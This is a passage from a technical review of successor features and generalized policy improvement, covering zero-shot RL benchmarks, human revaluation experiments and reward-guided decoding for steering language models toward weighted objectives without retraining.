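Those agents received exact measurements of their bodies. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that FB and HILP do much worse when they receive only images. To find the cause, the researchers compared versions of HILP on a task where the walker has to stand. With images, the agent's estimates of immediate reward still rose with the actual return, but its estimates of long-run value followed the return only weakly. The agent could recognise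 a good state without being able to predict reliably which actions would lead to one.

The image-processing network often focused on parts of the picture unrelated to movement. When Sun and colleagues trained it separately, to predict the next state and to infer the action taken between two images, HILP's value estimates again followed the returns closely. This is evidence that the weak point was the predictions of the future rather than the reward weights.

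Long distances are another difficulty for FB. Stojanovic and Proutiere (2026), in *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that FB predicts nearby events more reliably than distant ones because a single product F · B has to cover the whole environment. Their agent therefore travels in stages, heading for an intermediate state u and then switching to another policy.

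Let πu be the policy that heads for u and π the one that takes over there. Write M(s, u) for the expected discounted visits to u from s under πu. The ratio M(s, u)/M(u, u) is the average discount at the first arrival, since it divides out any later returns to u. The value of the combined journey is

value of πu from s + M(s, u)/M(u, u) × (value of π from u − value of πu from u)

In the earlier left-or-right example, the policy that goes left and takes x is worth 0.9 from the start and 1 at the left-hand state. Switching there to a policy that takes y, worth 10, gives 0.9 + 0.9 × (10 − 1) = 9, the best possible return, which ordinary GPI missed. All the numbers in the formula come from predictions the agent already has, so it can compare intermediate states without simulating the paths to them.

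Stojanovic and Proutiere train one network to choose intermediate goals and another to reach them. They report better results than methods that don't split the task this way, both for reaching goals and for more general rewards. For reaching goals, their method also matched the best existing methods that plan through intermediate goals.

### Improving one policy for every reward

A network that covers all codes must predict accurately for policies that may not appear in its training data. *SUAF* (Tang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the task by predicting the future under only the policy that collected the data. For a new reward, the agent improves that policy once.

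They work with the advantage of an action, which is its value minus the average value of the actions the policy would take in that state. The advantage has an immediate part, which the agent can calculate from the reward function, and a delayed part, which it has to predict. The delayed part is a sum of terms:

γ/(1 − γ) × [ σ₁f₁(s, a)β₁ + σ₂f₂(s, a)β₂ + … ]

Each β is an average of the reward multiplied by a learned function of the state and action, much like one entry of an FB code. Each f describes how the present action affects one aspect of the future, and σ measures the strength of that effect. The agent keeps the k terms with the largest σ.

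Tang and colleagues prove that no other choice of k terms gives a smaller squared error in the advantage, on average over rewards or in the worst case. For rewards with a typical size of 1, the worst error is γ/(1 − γ) times the largest σ left out. At γ = 0.9, leaving out a term with a σ of 0.1 can cause an error of 0.9.

The proof concerns the advantages under the old policy, so even perfect predictions may not lead to the best behaviour. In the left-or-right example, a policy that picks x and y equally often makes going left worth 0.9 × (1 + 10)/2 = 4.95. Going right is worth 1.8, so the agent goes left, which is the best route. But if the left-hand state had 20 actions, one worth 10 and the others worth nothing, a policy that picked among them at random would make going left worth only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the agent would go right.

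### How far zero-shot policies fall short

In small environments, researchers can calculate the optimal policy for each reward and compare an agent's performance with it. Tang's group did this in an open grid, a four-room grid and a taxi game where the agent has to find, pick up and deliver a passenger. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than the policy that collected the data, and 100 means it matched the optimal policy. They divided the rewards into a familiar set and a held-out set. The scores are averages over five data-collecting policies, with five runs for each.

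| Environment and rewards | TD-JEPA | FB | SUAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid, familiar | 99.3 | 92.9 | 76.8 |
| Four rooms, familiar | 90.0 | 77.3 | 51.0 |
| Taxi, familiar | −3.7 | −22.6 | 26.4 |
| Open grid, held out | 44.6 | 47.4 | 87.3 |
| Four rooms, held out | 34.7 | 38.5 | 63.6 |
| Taxi, held out | 0.9 | 8.5 | 30.0 |

In the two grids, TD-JEPA came within 10 points of the optimum on familiar rewards, but both TD-JEPA and FB achieved less than half of the possible improvement on held-out rewards. SUAF did better on held-out rewards but was further from the optimum on familiar ones, possibly because it improves the old policy only once. Tang's group suggests that the networks in FB and TD-JEPA generalize poorly to new codes, whereas SUAF needs only new averages, but they did not test this explanation separately. SUAF also scored higher on held-out rewards than on familiar ones in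 all three environments, so the two sets probably differ in difficulty as well as familiarity.

All the methods did badly in the taxi game. Its rewards depend on completing several actions in the right order, and a policy that collects data without pursuing a goal will rarely complete them in that order. On the familiar taxi rewards, FB did worse than the policy that had produced its data.

Exact optima are not available for simulated robots, but zero-shot methods can be compared with an agent trained on the test reward itself. Bendib's group trained such agents on the same recordings and treated their performance as a ceiling. Drawing codes from recorded behaviour brought the weakest zero-shot methods closer to that ceiling. Zheng's group and Tang's group compared zero-shot methods only with each other on these tasks, so their scores don't show how far the methods fall below it.

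Results from different papers are also hard to combine. On the same four walker tasks, FB averaged 400 in Tang's tests and between 338 and 661 in Zheng's, depending on the recordings. An older method, ICVF, led Tang's walker tests with 619, ahead of SUAF at 445 and TD-JEPA at 316.

SUAF had the highest average on held-out rewards in all four simulated robot environments, but its leads were smaller than the variation between runs. With the cheetah, for example, SUAF scored 573 (standard deviation 222) and one-step FB scored 530 (standard deviation 98). The paper states that all methods were retrained for this test, but its scores for familiar rewards are identical to those in its main results, so at least some of those figures may come from the earlier training.

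Handling objects was the hardest of the robot tasks. When a simulated arm had to move a cube to a given place, HILP succeeded in 30 per cent of attempts, SUAF in 21 per cent, TD-JEPA in 8 per cent and FB in 2 per cent. Success rates can also vary widely between rewards of the same kind. A four-legged robot using FB reached its goals in a large maze 25 per cent of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 2 per cent for one goal to 46 per cent for another.

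## Do people and animals revise their choices in this way?

Researchers can't observe a person's stored predictions directly, but they can infer some of them from the person's mistakes. In a typical experiment, a person learns which of several paths leads to the most reward. The researchers then change something near the end of the paths and let the person discover the change by starting partway along. They then return the person to the start and record the first choice. A person relying on cached action values would repeat the old choice, because they haven't walked from the start since the change and so haven't corrected those values.

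### What each design predicts

Suppose a hall has a room on either side. The left room leads to A or B, and the right room to C or D. The rewards are 0 at A, 15 at B, 0 at C and 30 at D. After some practice, a person goes right and then to D. They would choose B if placed in the left room.

Researchers can now change one of three things. In reward revaluation, the reward at B rises to 45. Going left becomes the best first choice, and the person would already choose B from there. In policy revaluation, the reward at A rises to 45. Going left is again best, but only if the person also switches from B to A in the left room. In transition revaluation, the rewards stay the same but the doors to B and D swap destinations, so the left room now leads to A or D. In all three tests, the person learns about the change by starting in the side rooms rather than the hall.

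The table gives the value of going left and of going right under each design, without discounting.

| Change | Cached action values | Successor representation, learned policy | Full planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 and 30 | 15 and 30 | 15 and 30 |
| Reward: B rises to 45 | 15 and 30 | 45 and 30 | 45 and 30 |
| Policy: A rises to 45 | 15 and 30 | 15 and 30 | 45 and 30 |
| Transition: B and D swap | 15 and 30 | 15 and 30 | 30 and 15 |

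The successor representation predicts one visit to B after going left and one visit to D after going right. The new reward at B therefore changes the value of going left, but a reward at A adds nothing because the representation predicts no visits there. GPI made the same error with the rewards x, y and z. After the doors swap, the representation still predicts a visit to B after going left.

### Better with new rewards than with new connections

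*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments of this kind. In the first, 58 people watched two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward, and rated which starting picture they preferred. They then saw only the later pictures, with either the two rewards swapped or the links between the second and third pictures swapped, depending on the game. Both swaps change the values of the starting pictures by the same amount.

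People's ratings shifted more when the rewards had changed than when the links had, t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01. Ratings shifted much less in games where nothing changed, so forgetting or careless answers cannot explain either result.

None of the three designs fits this result by itself. An agent using cached values would not shift in either case, and one that plans would shift equally in both, so a mixture of the two would also shift equally. An agent using the successor representation would shift only when the rewards change. Momennejad and colleagues therefore favour a mixture of planning and the successor representation. If 60 per cent of a rating comes from planning and 40 per cent from the successor representation, the rating adjusts fully to new rewards but only by 60 per cent to new links.

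People also answered more slowly after the links had changed, as they would if they planned more when their stored predictions were out of date. It is less clear how they would know when to plan, and the researchers acknowledge that recognising when planning is needed may be as hard as planning itself.

A simpler explanation is that people might rely on planning alone but learn new connections more slowly than new rewards. The second experiment tested this by adding policy revaluation, in which people have to learn only a new reward. If the simpler explanation were right, they should find policy revaluation as easy as reward revaluation.

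The researchers recruited 115 people online to guide a character through the rooms of a castle, and excluded 27 who had not learned the best choices. The odds that a person switched to the new best first choice were about 2.2 times as high after a reward change as after a transition change, and 1.9 times as high as after a policy change. Switching rates after policy and transition changes did not differ reliably (p = 0.58), but people switched more often after either than when nothing had changed. The mixture predicts this pattern. Each person made only one test choice per condition, so the result depends on comparing proportions across 88 people.

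### When policy changes turned out to be easy

*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with a different result. It tested 520 people, half of whom were high-risk drinkers. The researchers regarded the successor representation as a subtle form of habit, and had preregistered the hypothesis that high-risk drinkers would rely on it more. Half of each group searched virtual apartments for cash, and the other half searched virtual bars for drinks.

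Each environment had ten rooms and four possible paths. On the first four trials, participants had to take each path once. They then chose freely for 20 trials, spent nine trials relearning the later part of the environment, and made five test choices from the starting point without feedback.

In the apartments, the 130 low-risk drinkers' success after policy changes did not differ reliably from their success after reward changes. After transition changes, they switched no more often than they did by mistake in a condition that called for no switch. The full group of 520 participants had some success after transition changes, but far less than after policy or reward changes.

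In the full sample, the odds of success after a policy change were 0.79 times those after a reward change, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.20). The reported figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.55 to 1.13, so policy changes may still have been somewhat harder. Policy changes were much easier than transition changes, with odds of success about 20 times as high. That ratio comes from a model that allows for differences between individuals, and such models give larger ratios than comparing average success rates would.

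A successor representation for the learned policy should fail after policy changes. It could succeed if people had often taken the worst path during training, because their predictions would then include some visits to it. But the low-risk drinkers in the apartments took that path on only about 1 per cent of trials, and those who took it more often did no better.

Musial and colleagues suggest instead that people stored predictions under a random policy, which picks every available action equally often. In the hall example, someone who did this would expect half a visit each to A and B after going left, and half a visit each to C and D after going right.

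| Change | Value of left | Value of right | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 15 | Right, correct |
| Reward: B rises to 45 | 22.5 | 15 | Left, correct |
| Policy: A rises to 45 | 30 | 15 | Left, correct |
| Transition: B and D swap | 7.5 | 15 | Right, wrong |

These values are mostly too low, because the person will not choose at random in the next room. But the predictions give some weight to every reachable outcome, including those the person has learned to avoid. A new reward at A therefore raises the value of going left, and the person can compare A with B directly once in the left room. The predictions still contain the old connections, so they fail when the doors swap.

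The researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the data. It also needs to account for how people could form such predictions after only four walks, one along each path, which are too few for ordinary temporal-difference learning to carry information back from the last room to the first. In their simulations, the agent learned a one-step model during those walks, then used it to compute all the long-run predictions, assuming random choices. They suggest that a learning rule that updates every earlier step on a path at once could also form the predictions from so few walks.

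### The rival explanation returns

The new result revives the explanation that the castle experiment had seemed to rule out. A planner might move each reward estimate 90 per cent of the way towards what it observes, but each connection estimate only 10 per cent. After three visits, its estimate of a new reward of 45 would be almost 45, so it would pass the reward and policy tests.

After three visits to the swapped doors, however, the agent still gives the old connections a probability of 0.9³, or about 0.73. It values the left room at 0.73 × 15 + 0.27 × 30 ≈ 19 and the right room at 0.73 × 30 + 0.27 × 15 ≈ 26, so it goes right and fails the transition test. Random-policy predictions lead to the same pattern of successes and failures.

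Musial and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot settle the matter, but they consider random-policy predictions more likely. Their best version of that model stores predictions for only a few late steps near the rewards and adds some influence from cached values. Across all participants, it averaged 125.8 on a measure of fit where lower is better, compared with 130.9 for the slow planner with the same influence from cached values. Each average has a standard error of about 2.3, and the researchers did not test the difference statistically.

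Their other argument comes from response times. People answered fastest after transition changes, averaging 552 milliseconds, versus 599 after reward changes and 616 after policy changes. A planner would have to search through the rooms in every condition. Someone using stored predictions might answer faster when the rewards have not changed, because the old choice still looks clearly better.

This is the reverse of the slowing that Momennejad's group took as a sign of planning. Differences between the tasks could explain the conflicting results. Musial's participants were told to choose as quickly as possible, while Momennejad's had 20 seconds for each test rating. Musial's environments were also larger, so planning in them requires more computation. People may have planned in Momennejad's study and relied on stored predictions in Musial's.

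More practice with the changed connections would distinguish the two explanations. A slow planner would eventually learn the swap and choose correctly from the hall. Stored predictions for the hall would stay wrong no matter how often the person started in a side room.

Contrary to the original hypothesis, high-risk drinkers did not rely more on the successor representation than low-risk drinkers. Both groups adapted less well to changed rewards in the bars than in the apartments, although they had learned the original paths equally well. In the fitted model, the weight on random-policy predictions was 0.69 in the apartments and 0.63 in the bars, with the remaining weight on cached values. How well people adapt their choices to new rewards therefore seems to depend partly on the setting.

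### Planning around a default policy

Random-policy predictions work in the hall example, but they can fail even when the connections stay the same. Suppose the left room leads to rewards of 45 and 0, and the right room to 30 and 30. The averages are 22.5 and 30, so the person goes right and misses the 45. Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, make this point about any fixed policy. They note that the random policy happens to solve the castle experiment's policy test, but that it is easy to construct similar problems in which it fails.

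They propose a method in which the agent stores predictions under a default policy, such as choosing at random, but does not assume that it will follow that policy. The agent may depart from the default at a cost, which grows with the difference between its actual choice probabilities and the default ones. For a room with two equally likely exits, the value is

λ × ln[ ½ × exp(r₁/λ) + ½ × exp(r₂/λ) ]

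Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards behind the exits, and λ (lambda) sets how heavily departures are penalized. The value is close to the higher reward when λ is near zero and close to the average of the two when λ is very large.

With λ = 10, the left room is worth 38.2. The agent would take the exit to 45 about 99 per cent of the time, for an average reward of 44.5, minus a penalty of 6.3 for departing from an even split. The right room is worth 30, so the agent goes left. With λ = 50, the left room's value falls to 27.4 and the agent makes the same mistake as the random-policy agent.

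The advantage of this form is that the agent can find the values of all states together, without working out the best choice at each one in turn. With λ = 1, the equation is

exp(v) = M P exp(r)

The list r holds the rewards at the end states, and P holds the probabilities of stepping directly into each of them under the default policy. M is a table of how close the other states are to each other under that policy, taking into account any penalties along the way. Piray and Daw call M the default representation. It has the same role as the successor representation, but the agent can keep the same M when its goals change, even if the new best policy is very different from the default. In simulations of a seven-level decision tree with random penalties, the method found paths with total penalties almost as low as those of the best paths.

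A new barrier makes M wrong. Piray and Daw show that the agent can correct it by adding a second table, which takes little computation when only a few states have new connections. Musial and colleagues point out that their participants' failures after transition changes do not fit an agent that makes this correction.

The method also goes wrong where outcomes depend on chance. In one of Piray and Daw's examples, each of the two actions in a room leads to +10 or −10 with equal probability. The agent values the room as though it could choose the +10, and so prefers it to an alternative that is better on average. Piray and Daw predict that people will either make the same mistake or take longer so that they can plan properly. They say that, to their knowledge, nobody had tested this.

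### Evidence from animals

Rats can also revise a choice without retracing the path. Piray and Daw describe a version of a classic experiment by Edward Tolman, in which rats explored a maze with a reward in each of two end boxes. The experimenters then shocked them in one box. On their first run afterwards, the rats avoided the path to that box, although they had not walked it since the shocks. This is evidence against the rats relying on cached values alone, but a successor representation, a default representation and full planning would all produce the same behaviour.

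Brain recordings may be able to distinguish between these explanations. Grid cells in the entorhinal cortex fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves, and some researchers think they encode long-run predictions about location. If those predictions depended on the learned policy, the firing pattern should change whenever the animal starts using new routes.

Piray and Daw discuss an experiment by Derdikman and colleagues in which walls forced rats to run back and forth along a series of narrow corridors, and the firing patterns of the rats' grid cells changed. When rats learned to run the same route in an open space, the patterns stayed much the same. This fits predictions under a stable default policy better than predictions under the learned one, but it assumes that grid cells encode such predictions at all.

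Actions do not always follow present needs. Rats that have learned to associate a signal with a certain food will press a lever for that food more when the signal appears, even after eating their fill. Piray and Daw attribute this to a bias in the default policy, which the signal has shifted towards that food. When the food is worth nothing, no reward outweighs the bias, so the agent follows the default.

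### Hunger, thirst and separate values

In many of these experiments, the researchers change what a place contains. An animal's needs also change, and food may be worth little to it after a meal. *Reward Bases* models an animal that learns a separate value for each type of reward and weights these values by its current needs. The separate values are successor features with one feature for each type of reward, and the needs are the reward weights. When a hungry animal becomes thirsty, it can therefore switch at once from a path with more food to one with more water.

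These values have the same limits as other successor features. An animal with values only for food and water would have to learn a new value for salt, whereas an animal with a successor representation could value salt as soon as it knew where the salt was. The first animal would also undervalue a stream it had always passed without drinking.

### Repairing predictions between choices

People and animals could correct their predictions without walking again from the start, by replaying old experiences in memory while they rest. After the reward at A rises to 45, a person in the left room prefers A. If the person then mentally replays the step from the hall into the left room, the prediction for going left, which was one visit to B, can become one visit to A. The same replay would correct the predictions for the hall after the doors swap.

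Russek and colleagues describe a family of methods that build planning on temporal-difference learning, and Momennejad's group suggest replay as another way people might combine planning with a successor representation. Choices could then stay fast, because the extra work would happen beforehand. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* (2018) tested this idea with 24 people in a two-stage task, comparing blocks that required them to revise an earlier choice with blocks that did not. The results favoured replay.

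If replay does this, rest between relearning and the test should help most after policy and transition changes, and less after reward changes, because the old predictions are then still correct. In Musial's experiment, the breaks came between environments, so participants may have had little opportunity to replay before their test choices, which may be one reason they did so badly when connections changed.

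A person might also store no long-run predictions and instead choose by recalling individual experiences. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* applies a model based on episodic memory, the memory of particular events, to the picture task from Momennejad's first experiment. Such recall could make people better at adjusting to changed rewards than to changed connections if they more easily remember events with a similar lead-up. Someone imagining a walk from the hall would tend to remember what followed the left room on earlier walks from the hall, and so recall the old connection. By the time they imagine reaching the reward at B, the hall is further back and has less influence, so they are more likely to recall the newer reward. Better performance after reward changes therefore does not prove that people store a successor representation.

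### Choosing among old solutions

The revaluation experiments test what predictions people use, but not whether people keep several policies and compare them as GPI does. Testing this requires participants to learn several tasks in one environment and then face a new combination of rewards. *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* (2025) uses this design and examines the brain activity of 38 people for signs of reused policies. It also cites earlier behavioural data in which people tended to solve new tasks with solutions from old ones, as successor features and GPI predict.

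Reuse is easiest to recognise when it leads to a worse choice. Suppose a person can choose among three doors. The middle door leads to 10 units of wood and the right door to 10 units of stone. The left door leads to a room offering a choice of 9 units of wood, 9 of stone, or 8 of each. Someone trained first to collect wood and then to collect stone learns to take the middle door for wood and the right door for stone. In the left room, that person would take the 9 units of whichever material they wanted.

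When wood and stone are both worth 1, GPI values the middle and right doors at 10 and the left door at only 9, because neither old policy would choose the option there that gives 8 of each. Someone using GPI would therefore repeat an old solution and earn 10, while a planner would go left and earn 16. Someone using random-policy predictions would also go left, since the average of the three options there is (9 + 9 + 16)/3 ≈ 11.3, and would then find the option worth 16.

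If people usually repeat an old solution in such a task, they are not relying mainly on planning or on the random-policy predictions that Musial's group propose. They may use different methods in different tasks. Musial's program made everyone try every path before choosing freely, which would help people form predictions that do not depend on a goal, whereas training on one goal at a time gives them complete solutions to reuse.

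## Can a language model follow a changed reward without retraining?

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement-learning terms, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the probability the model gives each possible next token. The next state is the old text with the new token added.

Developers often adjust a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first train a reward model on people's comparisons of responses, so that it can score any finished response. They then train the language model to raise its average score, with a penalty for moving away from the base model they started with. The penalty is a strength λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability / base probability) over what the new model writes. For example, if the base model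 gives each of two tokens a probability of 1/2 and the new model always picks the same one, the penalty for that choice is λ × ln 2, or about 0.69λ.

The trained model does not need the reward model to generate text, and it keeps no separate record of the reward. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Souping*, write the relation between the best policy and its action values in a form equivalent to

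λ × ln(new probability / base probability) = Q − V

Someone with both models could therefore calculate how much better one token is than another. But this gives only one total per token, like the cached action values in the first section, and doesn't separate helpfulness from brevity. With the standard training methods, changing the balance between objectives requires retraining.

### Steering a frozen model

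Reward-guided decoding leaves the base model unchanged and adjusts its token probabilities as it writes. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a second network, a value model, to predict the final score of an unfinished response if the base model writes the rest. The steered model then chooses each token with a probability proportional to

base probability × exp(predicted score / λ)

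When there are several objectives, each can have its own value model, and the predicted score is the weighted sum of the models' predictions. Suppose the base model is choosing between a token that starts a short answer and one that starts a long answer, with λ = 1.

| Next token | Base probability | Predicted helpfulness | Predicted brevity | Probability when w = (1, 0) | Probability when w = (0, 1) |
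|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts a short answer | 0.80 | 1 | 3 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| Starts a long answer | 0.20 | 3 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.03 |

The method of Mudgal and colleagues closely matches successor features, though they do not describe it in those terms. Each objective's score can be treated as a feature that stays at zero until the response ends. Without discounting, a token's successor features are then the expected final scores, which the value models predict. Taking the weighted sum of these predictions is generalized policy evaluation with a library of one policy, the base model. Choosing tokens by this sum is one step of policy improvement, softened by the penalty.

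If the predictions are exact, the steered model's average weighted score is at least as high as the base model's, as with ordinary policy improvement. Keeping the base probabilities would give no gain and no penalty, so the expected gain from changing them must be at least as large as the penalty.

The predictions are still based on the base model writing everything after the next token, but the steered model will write it. GPI missed the reward for y because its predictions were likewise based on an old policy.

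### Why adding value models is an approximation

Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, give the best policy over whole responses. It generates each response with a probability proportional to

base probability × exp(R / λ)

where R is the response's weighted score. To get the probability of a next token, we add these products over all the responses that begin with it. The total is the token's base probability times the average of exp(R/λ) over the base model's continuations. The best policy therefore has the same form as reward-guided decoding, but with a different value for each token:

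V* = λ × ln( E[ exp(R / λ) ] )

This is the value Piray and Daw's agent uses, with the base model as its default policy. Reward-guided decoding with the base model's predictions uses E[R] instead. In E[R], the weights can move outside the average, which is why successor features work. In V*, they are inside an exponential and cannot. When λ is large, V* is approximately

E[R] + (variance of R) / 2λ

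The variance depends on the squares and products of the weights, and on whether responses that score well on one objective tend to score well on another. Separate averages for each objective contain none of this information.

Training each value model to predict V* for its own objective does not solve the problem. For weights that are zero or positive and add up to 1, the correct value lies between two sums:

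weighted sum of average scores ≤ V* ≤ weighted sum of each objective's own V*

The first inequality holds because the logarithm of an average of exponentials is never below the average of their exponents. The second holds because V* is convex in the weights.

Suppose λ is again 1 and the base model is equally likely to write token A or token B. After A, every response scores 6 for helpfulness and 6 for brevity. After B, the base model is equally likely to write a thorough answer, which scores (10, 0), or a curt one, which scores (0, 10), and the next token determines which.

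| Weights (helpfulness, brevity) | Token | Sum of average scores | Correct value | Sum of separate V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (1, 0) | B | 5 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | B | 5 | 5 | 9.3 |

When only helpfulness counts, the average scores make B look worse than A. The steered model chooses B only 27 per cent of the time and scores about 7.1 on average, while the best policy would score about 9.9. When both objectives count equally, the separate values make B look much too good, because one is based on a thorough answer and the other on a curt one, and no response can be both.

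A policy library would avoid both errors. After B, a model trained for helpfulness would score about (10, 0), and a model trained for brevity about (0, 10). GPI would give B a value of 10 when only helpfulness counts and 5 when both count equally, so it would rank the tokens correctly each time. But it would need predictions of every policy's score on every objective, or four sets of predictions instead of two.

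In general, steering by the base model's average scores solves the penalized problem only approximately, as can be seen from the formula for V*. *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) presents it as the solution, but assumes that the model has to change little, which is when the approximation is best.

### Changing the weights in practice

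Mudgal's group tested reweighting with a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They drew several candidate blocks of text from the base model, kept the one with the highest predicted score, and repeated this until the response ended. Selecting for a combined score of helpfulness and harmlessness made responses longer. Without retraining anything, they then gave length a negative weight during generation. Responses returned to about their original length, but a larger model used as a judge chose them less often than before.

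Their value models were far from exact. Given two finished responses, they identified the one people had preferred about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the reward model. They still worked when the researchers replaced the base model with another from the same family, even though their predictions were for the old one.

In *MAVIS*, Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) call the base model's values "fundamentally limited" because they are too low for good responses that the base model would rarely write. Their method trains a value model, uses it to steer the base model, and then retrains it on the steered model's responses. They prove that repeating these steps improves the policy for a single objective if the values are exact. For several objectives, they add the value models together, but they don't prove that this is optimal. Repeated training therefore reduces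 the first error in the table but can introduce the second.

The researchers tested the method on Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Each objective, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or humour, had its own small value model. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the steered system matched or beat models they had fine-tuned separately for each of several weightings of the objectives. A larger language model also compared responses to 100 prompts, with helpfulness and harmlessness weighted equally.

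| Compared with | Base model | Share of comparisons MAVIS won |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing the outputs of fine-tuned models | Llama-2 7B | 56.5% |
| Averaging the parameters of fine-tuned models | Llama-2 7B | 67.5% |
| One fine-tuned model with the weights in its prompt | Llama-2 7B | 35.5% |
| Mixing the outputs of fine-tuned models | Llama-2 13B | 59.5% |
| Averaging the parameters of fine-tuned models | Llama-2 13B | 62% |
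| One fine-tuned model with the weights in its prompt | Llama-2 13B | 62% |
| PARM | Alpaca 7B | 52% |

PARM is another decoding method, in which one network takes the objectives' weights as an input, much as universal successor features do. It needs retraining whenever someone adds an objective, whereas MAVIS needs only one more value model. MAVIS's 52 per cent win rate against PARM is 104 wins in 200 comparisons, too few wins to show a difference. The model with weights in its prompt won clearly in one case, but its behaviour followed changes in the weights much less closely.

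The score comparison is biased towards MAVIS, because Carleton and colleagues kept adding rounds of training until it scored higher than the baselines on the test prompts. They acknowledge that training the value models can take longer than fine-tuning one language model per objective.

Both methods require someone to supply the weights. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) instead aims to raise the score on whichever objective is doing worst, again using predictions of what the base model would write.

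### Successor features by name

*PAD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explicitly applies successor features to language models. Its network computes the reward weights from a description of what the user wants. The paper also restates Barreto and colleagues' bound on how far GPI can fall short of the best policy.

Two parts of the theory do not carry over fully. The value w · ψ is correct for a fixed policy, but Chen and colleagues also use it, with the same ψ, for the best policy under each set of weights. The formula for V* shows that this is not correct in general. Their decoding rule also uses a single set of predictions and doesn't compare stored policies, although they cite GPI.

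Steering Llama-3-8B towards helpfulness, harmlessness and humour one at a time raised its average score across three reward models from 0.32 to 1.28. Steering it towards all three together raised the score to 0.85. The best competing method averaged 0.74.

| Objective | Base model | PAD, one objective at a time | PAD, all three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.06 | 1.31 | 0.96 |
| Harmlessness | 0.83 | 1.03 | 0.85 |
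| Humour | −0.93 | 1.50 | 0.75 |

Most of the improvement came from humour. When all three objectives were combined, helpfulness fell slightly and harmlessness barely changed. PAD also did better than two other methods on preferences it wasn't trained on, such as for creative or expert answers.

Chow, Barreto and colleagues handle the non-linearity differently. They train a set of policies for different preferences and combine their token probabilities. The system learns the mixing weights by solving a small regression problem on the user's choices between responses, so these weights don't have to equal the user's reward weights.

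The method was tested with Gemma 3 models on three tasks: answering questions, writing prompts for an image generator and coaching people about sleep. Each task had five simulated users. On average, the method reached 83, 88 and 72 per cent of the performance of a model trained separately for each user. It also beat PAD and a variant, PAD-SF, that derives its mixing weights from successor features. But PAD-SF is a heuristic, so this result gives little evidence of how a full policy library with GPI would perform.

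The method needs many policies. Chow and colleagues trained 30, 32 and 15 for the three tasks, and performance dropped sharply when they used fewer than 7, 5 and 13. Their theory assumes that rewards are weighted sums of the language model's internal features. Even if this assumption holds, their bound on the lost reward doesn't fall to zero when the stored policies can reproduce the best policy exactly.

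### What steering costs

A fine-tuned model uses no more computation to run than the base model, but a steered model also has to evaluate possible tokens as it writes. Han and colleagues evaluate only the k tokens with the highest probability under the base model. If the base model uses m units of computation per token and the value model uses n, each step takes m + kn units. With k = 20 and a value model one tenth the size of the base model, that is three times the computation of the base model alone. A second objective with its own value model of the same size would raise it to five times.

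PAD uses one additional model for all objectives. Chen and colleagues report that generation with PAD took two to three times as long and needed about 17 gigabytes of extra memory.

Developers can avoid value models with best-of-N sampling, in which the base model generates N complete responses and the system returns the one a reward model scores highest. This is a simple form of planning. The system can simulate complete futures without learning how its environment works, because adding a token to a text has a known result. Best-of-N sampling can also follow any new reward function that can score a finished response, including one that is not a weighted sum of earlier objectives.

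Picking the best of many samples takes a lot of computation because the model has to write every response. Han's group found that their steered model produced summaries about as good as the best of 128 samples with at most a sixth of the computation. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the steered summaries in 49.1 per cent of comparisons.

Scoring shorter pieces of text can also reduce the computation needed for sampling. In *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) generate text from the base model one segment at a time and use an ordinary reward model to accept or reject each segment. They end a segment where the base model's uncertainty about the next token is high, because reward models score complete units of meaning more accurately than arbitrary fragments. The method cut decoding time by about 70 per cent compared with earlier decoding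 methods.

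## Does this design keep action tied to the agent's values?

An agent may act in line with its current values only because they haven't changed since it was trained. We can check whether its actions depend on those values by asking what it would do if they were different. In this section, an agent's "values" are its reward weights w, or whatever else determines how much outcomes are worth, not its action values.

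The timing of a change in values matters. If the weights had been different throughout training, even a caching agent would have learned different numbers and would now act differently. The three designs respond differently from one another only if the weights change now and what the agent has already learned stays the same.

### Changing the weights and nothing else

The commuter from the earlier example has three routes, which provide 1 unit of coffee, 1 unit of food, or 0.7 units of each. The commuter's weights are c on coffee and 1 − c on food. The table shows how often each agent takes the best route if every value of c from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

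| Agent | Share of weights with the best choice | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cached values, learned when c was 1 | 30% | 1 |
| Successor features for the coffee and food routes | 60% | 0.2 |
| Successor features for all three routes | 100% | 0 |
| Planning with a correct model | 100% | 0 |

The caching agent always takes the coffee route, which is best only when c is above 0.7. The agent with two stored routes fails to take the mixed route when c is between 0.3 and 0.7. Its choice still responds to its values, though, because it switches from food to coffee when c passes 0.5.

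The two agents with successor features also show that old values can still influence behaviour. When c is 0.5, they have the same weights, are in the same city, and differ only in which routes they learned earlier, but one earns 0.5 and the other 0.7.

### The case for the design

A cached action value is a single number that doesn't record the expected outcomes or the weights behind it. Successor features store how much of each outcome to expect, so new weights affect the agent's choices at once.

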